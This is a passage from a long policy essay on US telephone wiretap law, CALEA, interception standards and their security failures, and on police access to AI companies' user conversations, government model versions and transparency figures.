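- The company's help was necessary. After the agents' search, White saw "no conceivable way" to carry out the surveillance without a leased line.
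- Congress would not have objected. It had chosen to leave pen registers outside Title III's restrictions, and in 1970 it had ordered judges to compel help with full wiretaps, which invade privacy much more.

White considered the company's status as a public utility on a narrower question, whether it had any real interest of its own in refusing. He thought "a highly regulated public utility with a duty to serve the public" could hardly claim one, particularly as it used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud. Being a utility therefore weakened the company's objection, but White did not say that a court could compel only utilities. He cited older cases on the duty of ordinary citizens to help the police, but did not decide how far courts could enforce that duty. A company that is not a utility, and whose business the order would harm, has a stronger argument than New York Telephone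 had, though White did not say how much stronger.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the majority had forgotten that federal courts have only the powers Congress gives them. In his view that principle mattered most when a court authorised a secret invasion of privacy.

New Jersey Bell and other telephone companies contested orders to trace incoming calls. In *Application of the United States for an Order Authorizing a Telephone Tracer* (1979), the Third Circuit held that the 1977 ruling covered such orders, but that a company was entitled to a hearing on the burden of complying before a judge ordered it to help. In 1986 Congress passed a separate statute for pen registers that included its own duty to assist, so carriers no longer had much reason to argue about the All Writs Act.

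### Had the carriers been helping all along?

The best evidence of the telephone companies' goodwill comes from New York Telephone, which fought *United States v. New York Telephone Company* (1977) in the Supreme Court. According to the transcript of the argument, its lawyer, George Ashley, told the justices that the company had no wish to obstruct law enforcement and had "a long history of extensive cooperation". When a justice remarked on how much the company had done voluntarily, Ashley agreed and said it had acted within its rights as a private employer.

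In October 1975 representatives of AT&T and one of its local companies testified to a House subcommittee about national security taps. According to the *Background Memorandum* for a later hearing, their policy was to permit a tap through their equipment if the head of the FBI sent a letter stating that national security required it. They did not check whether the claim was true, no judge was involved, and no statute required them to agree. Hanselman had told the Senate in 1958 that customers could assume their lines were clean, but it is hard to know how far that was true.

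Telephone companies also listened to their own customers to protect their revenue, and this could end up helping the police. The Supreme Court's *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969) concerns a company's recordings of a subscriber's calls, made to catch him cheating on his bill. The FBI learned of the recordings, a grand jury obtained them by subpoena, and agents used them to get a warrant for his home. One federal appeals court considered this lawful. Another had held that a company must stop recording once it has enough evidence of the fraud.

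Several carriers, however, refused to help and went to court. Besides Central Telephone and New York Telephone, Illinois Bell, Michigan Bell and Southwestern Bell all contested surveillance orders in the 1970s and lost. The Supreme Court noted that New York Telephone had a policy of refusing voluntary help with installing pen registers. All of these carriers except Central Telephone, an independent company, belonged to AT&T's Bell System. AT&T would let the FBI tap a line on the basis of a letter, but its subsidiary New York Telephone would not rent the FBI a spare wire even under a judge's order.

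Telephone companies handed over billing records under subpoena because the law was settled. They resisted where they might be liable or where a court was asking their staff to take an active part in an investigation. Ashley said the company protected the privacy of calls except where "clear requirements of law" spelled out an exception. He complained that customers had sued telephone companies that got caught in the middle, and that Congress had promised immunity only for help with Title III taps. He found it "very strange" that the government claimed Title III did not apply to pen registers while relying on its immunity clause to reassure the company. He also said the company did not resist pen register orders when investigators followed the Title III procedure.

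Even a company worried only about lawsuits could have helped the FBI with national security taps without a warrant, because the taps were secret and a customer who never learned of one could not sue over it. In a gambling case, the customer would learn of a pen register at the trial.

The rival explanation is right that carriers cooperated informally, but it does not explain why the government repeatedly went to court in the 1970s for help it was supposedly already getting, or why Congress had to amend Title III. The law turned help that a company could give or withhold into a routine that investigators could rely on. Some of the pressure for a clear duty came from the companies themselves. Ashley was asking for a statute, and a company with a judge's order can tell its customers that it had no choice.

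### The bargain of 1994

By the early 1990s the carriers no longer disputed that they had to obey wiretap orders. But the FBI told Congress that digital equipment was making it harder to carry out taps that judges had approved. Congress passed CALEA because even a willing company might be unable to help, not because companies were unwilling.

In 1992 the FBI proposed a bill that would have applied to almost anyone who ran a communications system, including telephone networks, computer networks and private switchboards in office buildings. Violators would have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. Telephone and computer companies opposed the bill as expensive and unnecessary, and asked for examples of taps that had failed. No member of Congress would sponsor it.

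Privacy groups suspected the FBI of asking for more than it was losing. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* quotes the bureau's own 1991 prediction that digital telephones would in the long term "enhance the FBI's ability to collect, share and analyze information." The number of wiretaps that judges authorised also rose, from 564 in 1980 to 1,149 in 1996. The FBI replied that these totals did not show how many wiretaps investigators had been unable to carry out, or had never applied for because they knew the equipment would block them.

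In 1994 the bureau returned with a narrower bill, and its new director, Louis Freeh, lobbied for it in person. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who both had good relations with civil liberties groups, rewrote the bill and introduced it that August. Congress passed it in October, in the last days of the session, and President Clinton signed it on the 25th. The long title of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) gives its purpose as "to make clear" a carrier's duty to cooperate, which suggests that the duty already existed. But the act added a requirement that carriers make sure they would be able to help, when before they had only had to give what help they could.

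The FBI got its main demand, a binding rule for every carrier that served the public, which judges could enforce. Title 18 of the U.S. Code allows a court that approves a wiretap to order compliance with CALEA as well. The bureau gave up on covering every kind of network, and it got no power to approve or veto equipment designs. The Congressional Research Service reports that the industry, privacy groups and police all agreed that the Act was not meant to give police any new wiretapping authority. They have disagreed ever since about what preserving the existing authority requires.

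The carriers had wanted no mandate, but once one looked likely, they asked for control over how to meet it. Under the Act, the industry writes its own technical standards, and a carrier that follows them counts as complying unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, finds a standard inadequate. Carriers also secured federal money to modify their older equipment.

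Privacy groups were divided. EFF negotiated over the text and helped narrow it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed the bill to the end, arguing that the government should not require anyone to build networks for eavesdropping. The negotiators obtained several limits, the most important of which was on who had to comply. The law also bars police from using a pen register order alone to find out where a caller is, and requires them to get a court order, based on specific facts, for detailed records of a person's email use. A carrier does not have to decrypt messages that its customers encrypted themselves.

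### The exemption for information services

Congress excluded companies from CALEA's definition of a telecommunications carrier "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services." The Act defines an information service as one that lets people generate, store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications link, which would cover most of what people do with a chatbot. The House committee that reported the bill said it did not mean to cover companies such as internet service providers and the online services CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online.

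The exemption frees a company from having to design its service for wiretaps, but not from the 1970 amendment, whose wording now covers any provider of electronic communication services. An email company that receives a wiretap order must therefore still help as best it can. Since 1994 American law has imposed one duty to help when a judge orders it and a second duty, which applies only to carriers, to be ready to help.

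Congress also let the FCC widen the Act's scope without another vote. The FCC may treat a company as a carrier if its service has replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and doing so would be in the public interest. The clause was meant to keep the duty from disappearing when people moved their calls to a new technology.

### Broadband and internet calls

When the FCC defined "telecommunications carrier" in 1999, it included cable operators and electric utilities that sold telephone service, but excluded internet service providers. In March 2004 a group of law enforcement agencies petitioned it to reconsider, because more and more people were making calls over broadband connections that CALEA did not cover.

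In August 2005 the FCC used the replacement clause to extend CALEA to broadband companies that ran their own facilities and to "interconnected" internet telephone services, which could both call ordinary numbers and receive calls from them. It decided that broadband had replaced dial-up internet access, which ran over telephone lines that CALEA already covered, and that interconnected services had replaced ordinary calls. The order did not cover services that only let their users talk to one another over the internet.

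Universities, libraries and privacy groups sued, arguing that broadband access was an information service and that Congress had expressly exempted it. In June 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's decision by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a broadband service could be both an exempt information service and a transmission service that had replaced the telephone, so CALEA could apply to the transmission alone. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he thought the FCC had rewritten the exemption. Companies had until 14 May 2007 to comply.

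Edwards had the stronger argument about what Congress intended, because the committee report had listed internet providers among the exempt. But the majority's reading gives the replacement clause some effect, and without that reading police would have lost taps every time a household cancelled its telephone line. Eleven years after the Act passed, the regulator extended it by interpreting the existing text, without a new statute.

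### Where the extensions stopped

The FBI next wanted to reach communication services that run over the internet, such as encrypted email, social networks and calls between computers. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported that federal officials were preparing a bill to make all communications services capable of complying with a wiretap order. In early 2011 Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, told a House subcommittee that the bureau was "going dark", its phrase for the growing number of conversations that investigators had legal authority to hear but could not. In 2013 officials worked on another version that would have fined companies for not complying with wiretap orders. The administration sent neither to Congress, and in October 2015 it decided not to seek legislation.

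In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to give courts readable data even if the companies had encrypted it. They never introduced the bill. Three Republican senators introduced one with a similar aim in 2020, and it died without a vote.

Several things had changed since 1994. The companies were richer and more popular than the regional telephone companies had been, and many of their competitors were abroad. Computer security experts strongly opposed built-in access, arguing that criminals and foreign governments would find it too. The FBI also had less to lose, because investigators could already get stored email with a warrant and the gap was mostly in live and encrypted conversations. As with the Clipper Chip, much of what the FBI wanted was access that police had never had.

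In Britain, the Post Office, a government department until 1969, ran almost all of the country's telephones. Police who wanted a tap asked for a warrant from the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, and Post Office engineers connected it. No private company was in a position to refuse, and Parliament had never passed a law setting out how the system worked. In 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British law on telephone tapping was too unclear, and in the same year the government sold most of British Telecom to private shareholders. The Interception of Communications Act of 1985 wrote the warrant system into law and made warrants binding on the company that ran the network. A 2016 law also lets ministers require communications companies, including those that run messaging services, to maintain the ability to intercept. British carriers came under a broader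 duty than American companies did, though they had not fought the government as Central Telephone and New York Telephone had.

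## How interception was built into telephone equipment

For most of the twentieth century, police could tap a telephone without changes to the network's design. A pair of copper wires carried every call between a subscriber's home and a switch in the telephone company's local office. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by Congress's technical advisers, officers with a court order attached alligator clips to the right terminals and listened. AT&T set the standards for most of the country, so a method that worked in one city worked in others.

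### Why the clips stopped working

With digital equipment, a wire no longer carried just one conversation. A digital line can carry many calls at once by cutting each into short slices and sending the slices in turn, so a wiretap clipped to the line picks up fragments of all of them. About 80 percent of the major telephone companies' switches were digital by 1993, up from nearly half in 1989.

Call forwarding caused a different problem, which had also existed on analogue networks. A tap on a subscriber's wires catches only what passes along them. If the subscriber forwards incoming calls to another number, the switch redirects them and they never reach the tapped wires. Voice mail messages also stay in the carrier's computer until somebody collects them.

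Police had to tap mobile calls at the carrier's switch, which had a limited number of ports for taps, because a mobile phone has no pair of wires to tap. Its calls reach the network through whichever antenna is nearest, and a caller who drives far enough may move to another company's network mid-call.

Until AT&T was broken up in 1984, police were used to settling technical problems with a single local monopoly. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the CALEA bill, acknowledges that these deals escaped public knowledge and oversight. The break-up made technical problems harder to settle because police then had to deal with many more companies, each buying new equipment on its own schedule.

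### How many wiretaps was the FBI losing?

The FBI never published the cases on which it based its request for a law. In March 1994 its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that an informal survey of police agencies had found 91 occasions on which technology had stopped them from fully carrying out a surveillance order. Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the bureau went back to the agencies and raised the total to 183. It showed the details to two subcommittees on condition that they stay secret. The committee printed only a table of totals, which comes to this:

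| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too few ports on a cellular system | 54 |
| Dialled digits not captured at the same time as the audio | 33 |
| Speed dialling, voice dialling or call waiting | 20 |
| Voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Long-distance cellular calls and business telephone systems | 12 |
| Other | 42 |

The largest category was a shortage of capacity, which carriers could have fixed by installing more ports. In the next largest, police could apparently hear the call but did not get the dialed digits with it. The survey counted orders that police could not carry out *fully*, so some of the 183 must have partly worked. The table includes pen registers as well as wiretaps, and the committee did not report how long a period the table covered or how many orders had gone smoothly.

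Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, testified in August 1994 that agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps, but that some new technologies were making the traditional methods harder to use. In 1992 it had confirmed technical problems with call forwarding, optical fibre and some digital lines, but complained that the FBI had not properly defined what it needed. The General Services Administration, the federal government's largest buyer of telecommunications equipment, strongly opposed the FBI's first proposal that year, according to *GSA Memos Reveal that FBI Wiretap Plan was Opposed* (1993), a notice from the computer professionals' group CPSR.

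The most persuasive evidence for the FBI's case came from the other side, when Senator Leahy asked Roy Neel, the telephone companies' chief spokesman, whether police would soon lose much of their ability to carry out wiretaps. Neel answered that with some new services this was "probably true". The FBI had shown that certain taps were failing and that more would fail as the new services spread, but not that police were losing wiretaps in large numbers.

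Later evidence suggests that the FBI was right to worry about mobile phones but worried too much about landlines. More than ten years after CALEA, the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the required software in only 10 to 20 percent of their landline switches, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). When the auditors asked for examples of failed intercepts, the FBI gave them 23, all involving mobile phones or internet calls. This is partly because police had largely stopped tapping landlines, and 88 percent of the wiretaps that judges authorised in 2004 were for portable devices. But the landline taps that police still wanted seem mostly to have worked without the new software.

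### What a carrier must be able to do

CALEA sets out results and leaves the engineering to the companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier that receives a court order or other lawful authorisation must be able to:

- isolate all of one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, normally as they happen, without picking up anyone else's;
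- isolate "call-identifying information", meaning roughly who called whom, if it is reasonably available to the carrier, and match it to the right call;
- deliver both in a form that police can send over their own lines to somewhere away from the carrier's premises;
- do this without the subscriber noticing, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the tap.

Under an exception to the second requirement, police cannot use a pen register order alone to find out where a caller is, beyond what the telephone number reveals. When a suspect's call passes to another network, the original mobile carrier must also tell police which company now has it.

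Equipment vendors must also supply carriers with the features they need, within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, and a judge can order a vendor to provide a missing modification. The FBI's 1992 plan would have gone further and required manufacturers to design all communications equipment for wiretapping.

### From court order to monitoring centre

The European standards body ETSI divides the connection between a carrier and the police into three channels, called handover interfaces. *Lawful Interception (LI); Handover interface for the lawful interception of telecommunications traffic* (2009) names them HI1, HI2 and HI3. American carriers follow their own standard, but the main steps are similar.

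HI1 carries the authorisation for an interception. According to 3GPP, an international partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, the authorisation must identify the target, give start and stop times, and specify where to deliver the results. It must also specify whether police may have only the data about calls or their content as well. HI1 can be electronic, or it can be a document that an employee of the carrier reads and acts on.

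The carrier then enters the target's number into its system. This step is called provisioning. Before CALEA, the carrier and the police each had to send someone to the switch. Afterwards the carrier could set up a tap anywhere in its network from one central office, though one of its employees still had to activate it. Carriers and police told the Inspector General's auditors that this saved them a lot of time and travel. Centralizing the work also let whoever controlled the central system tap any subscriber.

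When the suspect makes or receives a call, the switch recognises the number, connects the call as usual and sends a copy to the police. This works much like adding a third person to a conference call, except that no sound comes back from the police end. Police can now intercept forwarded calls too, because the copying happens at the switch and not on the wires to the suspect's home.

HI2 delivers the data about the call: the numbers involved, when it began and ended, and events such as forwarding. Police want this data during the call. An FCC rule published by FindLaw requires an American carrier to send each message within eight seconds at least 95 percent of the time, and to time-stamp events to within a fifth of a second.

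HI3 delivers the content, usually with each side of the conversation on its own channel. Both streams arrive at a police monitoring centre, which may be in another city. They carry matching identifiers so that police computers can link a recording to the right call and case.

Keeping the channels apart lets a carrier follow the legal distinction between what people say and whom they call. An investigator with the equivalent of a pen register order receives data on HI2 but nothing on HI3. Two agencies can tap the same person, and the system must be able to keep their intercepts strictly separate. If two suspects call each other, the carrier handles the call as two intercepts.

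### The punch list

Congress asked the industry to write the American standard in consultation with the police. The FBI expected this to take about a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard was sixteen months overdue by March 1997 because the two sides could not agree on what wiretaps under the old system had given police. They also argued over how many lines police should be able to tap at once. Gregson's *FBI Offers CTIA Digital Wiretap Implementation Requirements*, a 1996 wireless trade press article, reports that the FBI looked for the most lines police had ever tapped simultaneously through one switch. The highest figure was 220, which the FBI considered an outlier, so it used the second highest, 120, as its benchmark for the busiest areas. The mobile carriers' association feared that its members would have to maintain ports that nobody used.

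The Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents manufacturers, adopted the J-Standard in December 1997 over police objections. The FBI and the Justice Department then asked the FCC to add capabilities that the industry had refused to include, which telephone companies called the "punch list". The Congressional Research Service counts eleven items on the list, while the appeals court that later heard the case counted nine. In August 1999 the FCC accepted six items, two of them only in part.

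Telephone companies and privacy groups sued together. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) struck down the four items they had challenged:

- all the digits a suspect dials after a call connects;
- messages showing when somebody joins a conference call, leaves it or goes on hold;
- signals from the suspect's use of features such as call forwarding;
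- signals that the network sends to the suspect's telephone, such as a busy tone.

The FCC had called all of these "call-identifying information" without explaining how they fitted the statute's definition, which covers a call's origin, direction, destination and termination. For example, it had treated a call-waiting tone as an origin and putting someone on hold as a "temporary" origin. The judges thought the lack of explanation especially serious because the FCC had not identified any deficiency in the industry's own definitions.

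The FCC had also neglected cost and privacy, which the law required it to consider. By its own conservative figures, the punch list added $414 million to a standard that already cost $916 million. The FCC called the extra cost "not so exorbitant". When a judge asked whether an increase twice as large would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

The digits people dial after a call connects raised the main privacy problem. They include bank account numbers, voice mail passwords and prescription numbers, as well as the telephone numbers that calling card users want to reach. The FCC knew that carriers could not separate the telephone numbers from the rest, yet it would have let police collect all the digits with a pen register order.

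The court upheld two disputed parts of the J-Standard. One gives police the location of the antenna that a mobile phone uses at the start and end of each call. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had objected that this would turn phones into tracking devices. The FCC replied that police could usually work out where a landline was from its number, so giving them antenna locations only preserved an ability they already had. That was a generous reading of "preserved", because a landline's number doesn't show where its owner has gone. The FCC rejected a request from the New York police for precise tracking throughout a call. The other part lets carriers hand over whole data packets, including their content, even though the FCC had not decided how police with only a pen register order should separate out the headers.

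The ruling gained the companies less than two years. In April 2002 the FCC gave fuller reasons, reinstated all four items and told carriers to provide them by the end of June. CDT's *CALEA Background* (2010) concludes that the FBI used a law meant to preserve its powers to expand them. Antenna locations and dialled digits support that view. Some other items, such as signals showing who was still on a conference call, look more like attempts to find out what a detective would have known anyway from listening to a two-person call.

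### How the feature spread

Manufacturers started designing switches to the J-Standard while the lawsuits continued. The work was slow, and in 1998 Lucent and Ericsson joined AT&T Wireless in asking the FCC for more time. The FBI helped by buying software licences from five suppliers (Lucent, Nortel, Motorola, Siemens and AGCS) for carriers to use. Carriers still had to set up and turn on the software, train staff and write security procedures, which is why so few landline switches were ready by 2006.

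Other countries had similar demands. In January 1995, three months after CALEA became law, the European Union's governments adopted a common list of what police needed from telephone networks. ETSI had published a version of its handover standard by July 1999 (ETSI, 1999). The mobile specification (3GPP, 2015) carries the names of seven standards bodies, from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India. It makes sense for a company that sells the same switches in dozens of countries to write the interception software once and include it in every switch. Carriers that do not need it can leave it turned off.

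Oram (1997) noted in *Congress Leaves FCC a Difficult Telephone Message* that mechanical switches took some work to tap, which had limited how many wiretaps police could run. Digital switches could make tapping unworkable without a built-in interception feature, but he warned that the feature could make tapping so easy that it became much more common. He was thinking of the police, but other people could use the feature too.

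### What built-in access cost in security

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment considered whether CALEA would make the telephone network easier to break into. It found no evidence at the time that the law would do so. But it warned that intruders might be able to find out whom the police were tapping, and that dishonest or careless employees could be a bigger threat than outside hackers.

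In the first major case, between about August 2004 and March 2005, someone listened to the mobile phones of roughly a hundred customers of Vodafone's Greek network, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and human rights activists. The network's Ericsson switches already contained software functions for copying calls to the police. The intruders planted their own software, which used these functions to send copies of the calls to a set of prepaid phones. Vodafone Greece had not bought the separate program that carriers use to manage taps and keep a record of them, so its staff had no list on which the extra taps could appear.

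The operation was discovered only because it disrupted some customers' text messages and Ericsson's engineers investigated the fault. Vodafone removed the planted software before the authorities could trace the phones receiving the calls. Greek investigators later linked some of those phones to the United States embassy in Athens, and in 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked there. No trial has established who ordered the taps.

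Greece is the clearest example of built-in access causing harm, because the intruders relied on a feature that existed only for wiretapping. The network's operator was not using the feature, and the vendor had shipped it without the safeguards that were supposed to go with it.

The American case is larger but less clear. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US officials say works for the Chinese government. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the group had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other carriers, and might have reached the systems the carriers used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that hackers tied to China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.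 The hackers had also copied some information that American police had requested under court orders.

By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI put the total at more than 200 American organisations and said the group had been active in 80 countries. In an advisory that month, American and allied agencies blamed known weaknesses in routers and similar equipment, which the owners could have fixed.

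This evidence does not show that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and they could have stolen the call records from a network without such systems. But the wiretap systems probably also exposed whom the police were watching, as the Office of Technology Assessment had feared. A foreign intelligence service would want to know which of its agents were being watched. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency advised officials and others at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which carriers can't read. The FBI had complained about that kind of encryption for more than a decade.

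In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FCC responded by ruling that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed that they certify a security plan every year. In November 2025, under a new chairman, it voted two to one to withdraw both, saying that the ruling had misread the statute and that carriers had agreed to strengthen their defences voluntarily. CALEA still requires carriers to build in access for interception and to control who can activate a tap on their premises, but the FCC no longer reads it as requiring them to secure the whole network.

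### What built-in access to an AI model would mean

A telephone switch with built-in access sends the police copies of a suspect's calls. A model that summarises case files doesn't carry calls, so the nearest equivalent is a version that does something for government customers that it refuses to do for the public, or one that runs where the provider can't see how those customers use it. Both already exist, mostly for national security agencies.

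In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work in classified settings. The company said the models refused less often when handling classified information and better understood intelligence documents and languages important to national security. Anthropic made these changes at the government's request, and no law required them. They did not remove the contractual limits that the Pentagon later objected to.

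OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, differs from ordinary ChatGPT more in where it runs than in the model it uses. A government agency can run it inside its own section of Microsoft's cloud, under its own security rules. A product can therefore be a "government version" and still refuse everything the ordinary version refuses.

No provider seems to have announced a general-purpose model retrained to refuse police less. Police may not need one, since an integrator can change a lot through settings. Microsoft lets approved customers loosen the filters that block violent or sexual text from the OpenAI models it hosts. Police products have good reason to use looser filters, because a filter that blocks descriptions of sexual violence would also block a report on a rape. Axon told the Associated Press in 2024 that it had access to more of the model's controls than an ordinary ChatGPT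 user, and had turned down its "creativity" so that Draft One would stick to the facts.

Approved customers can also ask Microsoft not to store their prompts for abuse checks, which leaves one fewer company able to notice misuse. Use on classified networks is even harder to observe, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know that a police department has it. The department or a contractor can retrain the model so that it stops refusing requests.

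As wiretap equipment developed, police got more reliable access, but the carrier remained the intermediary. Adapting an AI model for a government customer tends to remove the company from that role. If the provider's limits are supposed to protect the public, a separate deployment that the provider can't observe may matter more than a model with fewer refusals.

Police also do not need an interface standard like ETSI's when they operate the tool themselves. The standard exists because carriers control the points where calls can be copied, and many carriers have to deliver those copies to many agencies elsewhere. Carriers and agencies must therefore agree on how to name the target, match data to content and deliver the results secretly. A detective who uses Longeye on jail calls needs no such agreement. If the department changes supplier, it may have to move its files and retrain its staff,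 but nobody has to rebuild a network. The technical problem that led to CALEA therefore does not arise with these tools, though legislators could still act for other reasons.

Police requests for chatbot conversations could also come to need a technical standard. A chatbot company controls the point where police can get a suspect's conversations, and OpenAI answered its first known federal warrant with a spreadsheet. That is workable for a few hundred requests a year. If police wanted conversations live, or wanted thousands of them in a form their software could read, they would need agreed identifiers, formats and delivery times. ETSI already publishes a separate standard for handing over records that telephone and internet companies have kept, and extending it to chatbots would not require a major change.

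The security lessons of telephone interception apply most directly to AI companies. A system that can retrieve any user's conversations for the police would attract the same intruders as a carrier's wiretap system, and it might give them years of stored conversations instead of only the calls made during a tap. The Greek case also suggests that a company that trains a less restricted model for the police would do better to keep it separate than to add a hidden setting to the model everyone uses, because anyone who found a way to turn on the setting could use it too.

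## What the law can already require of AI companies

American police can already make an AI company hand over a user's conversations. It is much less clear whether a court could make the company change its product, because the best-known attempt, against Apple in 2016, ended without a ruling from a higher court. No American law gives police departments a right to be a company's customer, although the Defense Production Act might give some federal agencies that right.

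### The ChatGPT warrant

Homeland Security Investigations obtained a warrant to OpenAI in 2025 without knowing whose records it was asking for. Its agents had been looking since 2019 for a suspected operator or moderator of at least 15 dark web forums, according to heise's *Precedent*. From ChatGPT, they had only the text of some prompts and replies that the suspect had shown to an undercover agent. The prompts had nothing to do with the crimes, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The agents asked for the names, addresses and payment details on the account, and for the user's other conversations. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reports that the public learned of the warrant only because a court in Maine unsealed it and Forbes found it.

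Here police started with a record and looked for the person who wrote it. Lawyers call this a reverse search, because police usually start with a suspect and look for records about that person. Google has received many such demands to identify everyone who searched for a phrase or whose phone was near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a warrant for everyone who googled a particular street address. It might identify an arsonist, but it would also cover party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

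She thinks the ChatGPT warrant was properly limited because it could match only an account that had received the same long, distinctive replies, and the agents had good reason to connect that account's owner with the sites. But she worries about future warrants. If OpenAI can find the account behind a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered the same prompt, and a prosecutor might ask for everyone who sought advice about an abortion or a protest.

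OpenAI's policy on government requests gives users some protection by requiring police to provide enough information to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they want. But a company can't defeat a court order by citing its own policy. It would have to persuade a judge that the warrant was too broad. In her later analysis, written shortly before the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, a challenge to a warrant for data on everyone near a crime scene, Pfefferkorn doubted that any outcome would settle the matter for chatbots.

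The legal basis for these warrants is also less firm than it looks. The Stored Communications Act covers companies that provide communication services and companies that store or process data for the public. In the sworn statement supporting the warrant, the agent cited the provisions for both types without specifying which applied to OpenAI. Pfefferkorn thinks this suggests the government accepts that the Act covers AI companies, but she admits the agent may have reused a template written for email.

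If a court decided that the Act did not cover chatbots, the Act's warrant requirement would no longer protect users, and police could try to get conversations with a subpoena, which no judge has to approve in advance. Users would then have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, and they might also depend on the company's own rules. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes whether the Fourth Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as an open question. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants together.

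### What the companies keep

No federal law sets how long an AI company keeps its users' conversations. Google's handling of location data shows how much a company's own choices matter. After Google began complying with warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

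Police can stop a company from deleting records while they apply for a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to preserve an account's data for up to 90 days on request, and for another 90 if police ask again. Under the statute, such a request covers only what the company already holds, so police can't use it to collect future conversations.

A court can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as the judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI did in May 2025 with the company's output logs. According to Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and material from paying business customers, which OpenAI had been keeping for 30 days. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. The lawsuit was private and no user was suspected of anything, but while the duty lasted, police with a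 warrant could in principle have asked for conversations that users believed they had deleted.

During the same lawsuit, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that nobody else, including the company, could read them. Automated systems would still look for safety problems, and a small team might see the most serious cases. If OpenAI does this, most conversations will be out of reach of a warrant. Legislators who wanted that access back could start by requiring the system that passes some conversations to human reviewers to pass on others.

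### How often governments ask

The latest figures from the two companies are below. In an emergency request, police say someone's life or safety is at risk and there is no time to go to a judge.

| Company and period | Content | Non-content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
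| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The 2026 numbers come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which gives the number of requests received but not how many led to disclosure. Total requests rose from 309 to 794 in six months. Most of the growth was in requests for names, email addresses and payment details, which suggests that police increasingly use ChatGPT accounts to identify people, as they do email accounts.

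The law allows a company to hand over data in an emergency but does not require it to. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025. It does not explain why, though some of the other nine may have concerned accounts that it couldn't find.

Anthropic provided data in both of its content cases, which covered eight accounts, and in seven of the twenty others. By late July 2026 it had not published figures for the first half of that year. Its numbers are much lower than OpenAI's, partly because ChatGPT has far more users. Anthropic also tells governments to take their requests directly to its customers where possible. This makes sense because its model runs inside other businesses' products, and those businesses often have the fuller record.

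### Reports that no court ordered

AI companies send the authorities far more information than police demand from them, mostly about child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079.

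The law does not require providers to search for the material. Congress had a constitutional reason to be careful. If the government forces a company to search its users' messages, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and could then exclude evidence from a search without a warrant. A law ordering AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of crime would raise the same problem.

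For violence, by contrast, American law permits a company to warn police but does not require it to. OpenAI changed its practice because of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had found and banned her account the previous June but did not report it, because the activity fell short of its threshold for involving police (Turki 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

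Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned that they would regulate if nothing changed. The company then promised to use more flexible criteria and set up direct contact with Canadian police. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, a company vice president said OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

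OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides what to report to police. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. If it is one of the few that suggest serious harm, other staff investigate further. The company tells police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method or a time.

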